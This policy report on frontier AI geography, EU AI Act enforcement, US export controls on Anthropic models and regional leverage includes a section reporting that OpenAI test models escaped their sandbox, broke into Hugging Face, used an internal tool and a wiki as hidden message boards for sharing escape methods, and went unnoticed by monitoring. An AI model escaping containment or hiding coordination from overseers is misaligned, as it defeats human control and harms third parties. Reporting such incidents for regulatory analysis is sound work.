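Companies have announced 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, all of Europe will have around 2 GW of AI compute at the end of 2026. American chip sales can quickly turn a small country into a large host of AI compute. McGuire notes that the 35,000 chips the United States planned to sell to the UAE in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

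Suppose an American developer trains its next model in the UAE. The Emirati government could inspect the building, tax it or cut off its electricity, but the managers who decide how to train, test and release the model would still be in California. American authorities could give the company orders under the nationality principle and attach conditions to the export of the chips. After the training run, the company could copy the weights to the United States and delete them from the Emirati servers. The host would then have little power over the company, so it would have to bargain for access or information before supplying the land and electricity.

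The change would make little difference to regulators in third countries, because they would still need to deal with the same company and the same American authorities.

A host could gain more if it started its own developer and kept some of the chips for it. It would still need researchers, customers, and permission to keep importing chips. China might one day become an alternative supplier, but in December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips outside China.

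### A forecast of regional shares

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates each region's share of AI compute in 2031. It starts from an earlier forecast of world AI compute by the AI Futures Project and slows the growth to allow for bottlenecks in chipmaking. It projects that world capacity will rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW in 2031. As a check, it calculates how many chips the world's most advanced chipmaking machines could produce, and finds that half of their capacity would be enough to meet the forecast.

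They used a different method for each region:

| Region | Share now | Share in 2031 | How the authors estimated the 2031 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not given | Just under 70% | What remains after the other regions |
| China | About 11% | About 15% | An assumption in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project |
| Europe | About 5% | Slightly above 5% | A database of existing and announced data centres |
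| Rest of the world | Not given | About 11% | An assumption, supported by announced projects |

The European estimate has the most evidence behind it, although companies may never build some of the announced sites and may not have announced others. The American share is the weakest estimate, since any error in the other three changes it. The figure for the rest of the world also involves some guesswork. An 11% share would be about 41 GW, but the very large projects listed in six countries, including the UAE, India and South Korea, total almost 24 GW.

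China's share looks larger than it should because the paper measures it in electricity, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. In H100-equivalents, the paper puts China's current share at only about 5%, half the customs-based estimate.

The paper also describes a scenario in which Europe tries much harder and reaches 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031. Most of the gain would come from America's share, but the United States would still have about 60%.

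### The odds over two and five years

The percentages below are rough judgements from the evidence above. "American" here includes companies with an American parent, such as Google DeepMind.

| Outcome | December 2028 | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| The company with the most capable model is American | 90% | 75% |
| That company trained the model mainly in the United States | 85% | 65% |
| A company that is neither American nor Chinese is less than a year behind | 60% | 50% |

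Two years is a short time to build data centres and chip factories, so by 2028 the gigafactories will barely have opened, if they open at all, and Chinese memory makers will still be expanding. A Chinese company could take the lead by then, but it would probably need both an unusually good idea and large imports of American chips.

By 2031, a collapse in American investment or a change in export policy could have had time to affect where frontier AI is built. So could vertically stacked processors, which Huawei expects to use in its AI chips from 2030. The five-year figure is especially uncertain because AI's contribution to research could either make the leader impossible to catch or help a follower work around its shortage of chips.

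Training is more likely to move abroad than the companies themselves, because American developers can rent machines wherever there is electricity. But they have reasons to keep their most sensitive training runs in the United States, such as the risk that someone steals the model weights.

Chinese companies will very probably remain in the second tier, unless one of them takes the lead. Europe's place in that tier is less secure, because Mistral could be anywhere from six months to more than two years behind the leaders. If AI speeds up research mainly for the leaders, staying within a year of them will get harder.

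A regulator could watch for these signs that the odds are changing:

- A Chinese model matches the best American one in several fields, on test questions that its developer could not have seen.
- A Chinese developer trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips.
- CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM well before the end of 2028.
- The United States allows much larger chip sales to China, or stops Chinese companies from renting American chips.
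- The largest American companies cut their spending plans because of weak returns or expensive credit, and not because of late deliveries.
- The next EU budget includes the €4 billion for gigafactories, and European developers book a large part of the capacity.
- A leading American developer trains its best model abroad, or moves senior researchers and decisions about releases there as well. The second would matter far more to regulators.

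## What can a regulator require of a developer in another country?

A regulator can require a great deal of a foreign developer that does business in its territory, and much less of one that doesn't. The European Commission regulates foreign companies by attaching conditions to sales in the EU, as it does for imported toys. The AI Act applies this method to general-purpose AI models. The method works less well for models that a developer uses only internally, because there may be no sale to attach conditions to.

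### Who counts as a provider

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider". The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* covers any person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. The European Commission applies the rules to every provider that places a model on the EU market, including those with no office there.

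A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples, which the law firm Freshfields lists, include an API, a public repository, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. A developer that runs its model in Iowa and sells access to a customer in Lyon has therefore placed the model on the EU market.

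For the air traffic control assistant, the American developer is the model's provider. The European supplier doesn't take over that role by adding instructions and documents. Even companies that retrain a model become its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the retraining must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

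A developer can also choose to stay outside the Act. For American providers who want this, Weil, another law firm, recommends contracts that exclude use in the EU.

Developers that sell AI models in the EU from abroad must first appoint an authorised representative there. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can deal with the representative instead of the developer. A representative who has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office might therefore learn of violations from the representative, although the representative may know only what the developer has told it.

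### What a provider must do

All providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. Providers of open-weight models with a free and open licence are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models because it treats these models as posing "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold (WilmerHale, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number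 of users.

RGPD's *Article 55* gives the text of the extra duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These instructions are broad, so most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. For example, the law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines, such as five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the Code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a developer that doesn't follow it or a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google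 and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code still leaves developers a lot of discretion. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Code names the stages at which a developer must disclose something but lets the developer decide what is relevant. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, for instance, it cautiously counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. A developer that counted refusals as failures would make its model look safer, and the AI Office would have trouble comparing the two developers' results.

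### What the Commission can do

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers:

- **Demand information.** Under Article 91, it can request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluate the model.** Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or by other means, including access to source code.
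- **Request corrective measures.** Under Article 93, it can tell a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Impose fines.** Article 101 sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, and also for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request for corrective measures.

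The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has set up a tool for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). Both could help a distant regulator, since employees know things that are not in the documentation.

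Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but the Act's penalty for ignoring the request is a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. This contradicts the text of Article 93, but he has a point in practice, because the Commission relies on the developer to withdraw the model. Even a willing developer could not recall an open-weight model.

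### The first enforcement test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and then broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself but did not know whose model was responsible.

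Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises what OpenAI staff later told a security conference. Copies of the model had used an internal software tool as a message board to share ways of getting out of the sandbox. OpenAI found the board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring system had not raised the alarm, and staff noticed the problem about two months late, while looking into an unrelated outage.

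At the end of July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, EU officials said at a briefing that Euronext carried. The Commission then made its inquiries more formal in stages:

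- **Late August.** The Commission used its new powers for the first time. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It didn't name the recipients, and said it was already in close contact with some developers.
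- **Early October.** It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. It had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays. The Commission wanted more detail, including whether the agents had affected organisations based in the EU.
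- **November.** It asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's questions, but neither they nor the Commission has published the answers. In early December the Commission was still assessing them. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has shown that it can get two American companies to answer questions, but not yet that it can check the answers or make either company change what it does.

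OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The company sent the Commission an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it.

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

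The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Scannell believes this means the Hugging Face incident falls outside the Act, and told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Küsters also thinks the incident is probably not covered, and adds that the duty to report incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market.

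The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The break-in affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

This is the weakest argument for applying the Act. It makes sense as policy, but a developer places a model on the market by making it available in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face. The Act does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase seems to describe tests a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan this one.

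A better argument is that using a model inside the company can itself count as placing it on the market. The Commission told MLex that it might, depending on the case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that companies cannot assume unreleased models are out of scope. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways to read the Act's scope provisions as covering internal models, and tests each against the research exemptions.

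When a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the Act treats the model as being on the market, unless the company uses it for purely internal processes. Weil reads this exception as requiring two things, that the model is not essential to a product or service for others and that it does not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists a third condition, that the model does not pose systemic risk. Frontier models nearly always pose such risk, so the exception would rarely help their developers.

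The EU AI Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, including the company's own use there. If only OpenAI's staff in California use a model, the European Commission would need another way to bring it within the Act. The Commission's case is stronger if staff in OpenAI's Dublin or Paris offices use it too.

The Commission's safest course is probably to rely on a model that OpenAI had already released. An internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The European Digital SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run. Because providers must reduce risks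 that stem from development, the Commission could then examine how a company tests a model that it later sells. Whether the rules cover a model that never leaves the company would remain in dispute.

OpenAI could also object to the timing, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The first fine could well be for an incomplete or misleading answer to the October request. Giving such an answer is an offence in itself, so a fine for it would avoid both problems.

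Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption is as broad as Scannell believes, Lagodinsky thinks the EU would need to update the Act. That would take longer than the current investigation, and developers would keep testing stronger models in the meantime.

### Will developers apply European rules everywhere?

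Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe companies applying EU rules worldwide even where no other government requires it. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers everywhere. If the same happened with frontier AI, people in Kenya or Brazil would benefit from European safeguards even if their own governments had no leverage over the developers.

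In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to become global standards. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for that market.

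The EU has about 450 million people and many businesses that can pay for AI, so few developers would want to lose that market permanently. But computing power is scarce, and a developer that leaves Europe can sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere. Losing some European business is therefore less of a threat than it would be if data centres had a lot of unused capacity.

The AI Office has strong powers, but perhaps not enough staff to use them fully. The Act is stricter than most other AI laws, but the Code leaves important judgements to developers, and the EU has already postponed other parts of the Act.

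European users will stay in Europe whatever the rules are, which helps the Commission regulate the models they use. But most laboratories are already outside the EU, so the Commission can influence how they train and test models only as long as they want to sell in Europe.

Whether a developer can make a separate European product depends on what the rule requires. Training a frontier model is too expensive to do twice, so a rule about training data or about testing the finished model is likely to affect everyone who uses the model. Developers can much more easily vary access by region. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after releasing it in some 180 other countries and territories. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A developer could also recall a model in the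 EU and keep selling it elsewhere.

The threat of a ban is more useful to the Commission than a ban itself. If a developer withdrew from the EU, the Commission would lose its main basis for regulating it, but the developer's model could still attack European servers. The Commission might then have to deal with the model's effects without any right to demand information about it.

There is little evidence that the Brussels effect is already working on frontier AI. The largest developers publish safety policies that apply worldwide, but Anthropic and OpenAI each had one by the end of 2023, before the AI Act became law. The effect will most likely be partial, with developers writing one set of safety documents and running one set of tests for the whole world, but applying the EU's deadlines, restrictions and incident-reporting rules only in Europe.

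American politics could weaken even this. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Bradford's conditions concern what companies gain and lose, and don't cover retaliation by a host government on their behalf. The threat is serious for Europe because its planned AI gigafactories will probably need American processors.

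The pressure may have eased since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. The EU hopes that a weaker Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it harder to present the EU's questions as an attack on American companies.

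### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Foreign companies above a certain size, such as those with at least a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a representative there. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

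South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. No frontier developer would change a model to avoid a fine that small. The government will have to rely on companies' concern for their reputation and their wish to keep selling in South Korea.

California is in a very different position because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Its main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

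| | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act | AI Basic Act | SB 53 |
| Training compute that brings extra duties | More than 10²⁵ calculations | At least 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Models used only inside the company | In dispute | Not clearly covered | Covered |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won | $1 million per violation |

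SB 53 avoids much of the European dispute because it mentions internal use directly. Large developers must assess whether their own use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could argue that the break-in doesn't meet that test.

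California doesn't have to rely on SB 53 alone. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A legal nonprofit has brought a separate case under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit. Neither case depends on whether OpenAI placed its model on the European market. The state can also ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents and its managers to testify, and OpenAI can't end the state's case by withdrawing a product.

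Regulators elsewhere may learn from these cases, since evidence often becomes public in American courts. They will learn less from SB 53 itself, because the reports developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, however, the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year.

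## Who decides whether a region can use or test a model built elsewhere?

The developer decides first, but its host government can overrule it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, but this power works best when the developer's own government allows it to comply. In June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from supplying two models to foreigners, a ban that no European law could have lifted.

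### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos as too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave an early version, Mythos Preview, only to organisations in the Project Glasswing programme. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same day it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners for defending computer systems.

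Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

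Lutnick's letter did not explain the specific danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

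Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that others suspected a political motive because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The government's general worry was still reasonable, since a broader jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. But on the evidence so far, the order took a lot away from legitimate users and did very little to hinder attackers, who could get the same help from Kimi.

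### How an export rule reached a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect without a public rule, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends them to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Other departments didn't review this letter, and the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the review wasn't required, according to S&P Global.

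The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

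The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had taken roughly the opposite position on cloud software, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to treat remote use as an export. If receiving answers through an API counts as an export, the US government can cut off almost any foreign user of an American closed model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it so quickly that the courts may never settle the question.

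### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early Glasswing partners, including Cisco, had kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout.

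Allied governments received no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption, and a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. EU officials also held talks with the White House.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
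- work with the US government on how it releases these and future models;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

The department can bring the controls back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and includes no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users abroad had lost the model for 18 days, and only Anthropic and the US government had negotiated the terms of its return. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

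If the European supplier's air traffic control assistant had relied on Fable 5, it would have stopped working overnight between Friday and Saturday. The supplier would not have known when it would return, and EASA would have had no part in the decision.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that people should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a regulator planning for the next interruption should care more that the US government has said it can cut off access again.

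### The EU's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted access to Mythos because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers use them. About 40 American companies and some government bodies had access first, according to The Next Web. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview in April and found it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Germany's cybersecurity agency talked with Anthropic but did not get to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

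Commission officials met Anthropic four or five times in the spring and flew to San Francisco to press their case. They also warned that they would use their August powers to get access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of May Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, but the two still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. The American order arrived before they had finished, so ENISA lost the offer before it had any access.

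Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the talks went on for another two months after the US government lifted the controls, partly about how far ENISA could use the model. On 10 September, 93 days after selected partners received Mythos 5, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it. The export controls account for only 18 of those days, but it is hard to say how much of the rest was Anthropic's choice, because in July the company was still consulting the US government about foreign partners.

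ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The agency can compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received earlier, but it could not test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September with better cybersecurity skills. The EU's testers therefore started on a model that was already out of date.

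It is also unclear whether the AI Act helped. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the testing falls under Article 55, but Article 55 lists the developer's duties and gives regulators no right of access. The Commission credited only its "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The approach of August may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but the Commission doesn't appear to have used its formal powers.

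Even Britain's earlier access is not guaranteed. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before launch, although American testers had it. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. It may be an exception, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. But AISI, one of the most capable testers in the world, still depends on developers volunteering their models.

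The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a standard way for European bodies to get access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten the next negotiation, because secure access was one of the things the two sides had to settle in June. It won't help if a developer or the US government refuses access.

### The US government's early look

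On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to advanced models. Developers may give US officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The framework is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement, according to its text. Officials had 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

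In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse government requests. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Spencer Fane considers the framework coercive because a developer that declines to cooperate knows what happened to Anthropic.

Other regions may benefit from this arrangement if American testers find a dangerous flaw before the model reaches anyone. But they have no right to see the test results. They may also have to wait through the government's 30 days and a limited release to partners that the government knows about or has approved.

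### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

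The draft is almost the reverse of the June order, which restricted Americans from serving foreigners over the internet. It would not affect a European company that uses a Chinese model through an API or has already downloaded an open-weight model. But if the Chinese government refused or delayed licences for the best of the next generation of open-weight models, foreign users could keep their old copies, but these would fall further behind each month.

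### What leverage does a receiving region have?

A region may need to persuade the developer, the developer's host government or both. In July, experts the European Commission had consulted saw substantial leverage in the EU's market size, regulatory strength, industrial base and leadership in parts of the AI supply chain. Each of these also gives the developer or host government a reason to respond.

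Market size gives Europe the most leverage over developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI want European customers. A developer can respond to that leverage by delaying a product or keeping a model in a small private trial. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* suggests that Anthropic's closed preview may have kept Mythos outside the AI Act altogether, though that argument gets weaker as more European organisations join the trial. Market size did not help Europe during the June order, because European revenue would not persuade Anthropic to risk criminal penalties at home.

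Restricting chipmaking equipment could put more pressure on the US government. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best processors. The Dutch government could refuse export licences for new machines or restrict ASML's servicing of old ones. This would hurt Taiwan first and take months to affect an American developer. It would also hurt Europe, which needs the same processors for its gigafactories. The US government could retaliate by restricting chip sales to Europe, or by withholding the light sources that ASML builds for these machines in San Diego. The threat might discourage a cutoff lasting years, but it would be far too large a response to one lasting 18 days.

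European manufacturers, airlines and hospitals also have industrial data that developers can't find on the public web. A region could offer some of it in exchange for early access to models. Developers could avoid the bargain by making deals with individual companies, buying similar data elsewhere or generating artificial data. The region would also lose its leverage once a developer had trained on the data, so it should hand the data over in stages.

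Local data centres offer less protection than they seem to. Lutnick's letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States, so a copy of Fable 5 running in Frankfurt would have needed an American licence to serve German customers. Threatening to cut off a data centre's electricity would only encourage the developer to move its work, as in the Emirati example. European-controlled data centres are more useful for running fallback models, although the US government could attach conditions to the chips inside them.

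Britain's alliances didn't get it an exemption, and Glasswing's members included NATO. A host government can also weaken an alliance by offering early access to one ally at a time, perhaps in return for softer regulation. The Commission's experts recommended working with trusted partners that face similar constraints. That seems more promising than each government asking for its own exemption, especially if the partners agree beforehand not to accept separate deals.

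The size of the EU's market, backed by the AI Act, probably helped ENISA get its place in Project Glasswing, though OpenAI's willingness to supply the EU must have helped too. There is little sign that foreign pressure ended the June order. The Commerce Department cited Anthropic's commitments to the US government, and officials had already indicated they preferred a worldwide reversal to exemptions for allies.

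### Can a region fall back on another model?

The simplest fallback in June was the model that customers had been using the week before. Another option is a second supplier. According to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*, OpenAI offered the EU GPT-5.5 while it was waiting for Mythos, and AISI had found the two models about equally good at cyber tasks. But two American suppliers have the same host government, and by the end of June the US government had limited the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

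| Fallback | If the first developer refuses access | If the US government restricts new models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same developer's older model | May still be available | Probably works, as in June 2026 | The developer can retire it |
| A second American supplier | Works | Its newest model may be restricted too | Same host government |
| A Chinese open-weight model | Works | Works | Some months behind, and new versions may need a Chinese licence |
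| A European model | Works | Works, but new chips may be hard to get | Probably further behind |

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that French leaders called for more support for Mistral after the June order. A European model is the best protection against decisions in both the United States and China. It is also the most expensive fallback, and customers might still choose it only in an emergency. Open-weight models are available now, and an organisation can keep a tested copy on its own machines for much less. A sensible hedge would be to do that first and treat a European frontier model as a longer-term project.

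The Commission's experts called weaker models an "imperfect substitute" for frontier ones, and how imperfect depends on the job. An assistant that summarises weather reports could probably run on a model eight months behind the frontier if the supplier has already tested the replacement in its product. The supplier's contract should also require the developer to give notice of any government restriction. A weaker model is a much worse substitute in cyber defence, because attackers may use a better one to find flaws.

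Fallback models help least with testing. ENISA can learn something about how Mythos 5.1 behaves by testing Mythos 5, but almost nothing by testing a model from Mistral or Moonshot.

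## Do regional regulators have the people, money and expertise they need?

Most regional regulators don't have the people, money and expertise they need. Britain has one of the world's most capable government testing teams but little legal power over developers. The European Commission has that power, but probably too few people who can test a frontier model. Most other governments have neither the legal power nor the staff. A small country could still do some of the work cheaply with a few good people.

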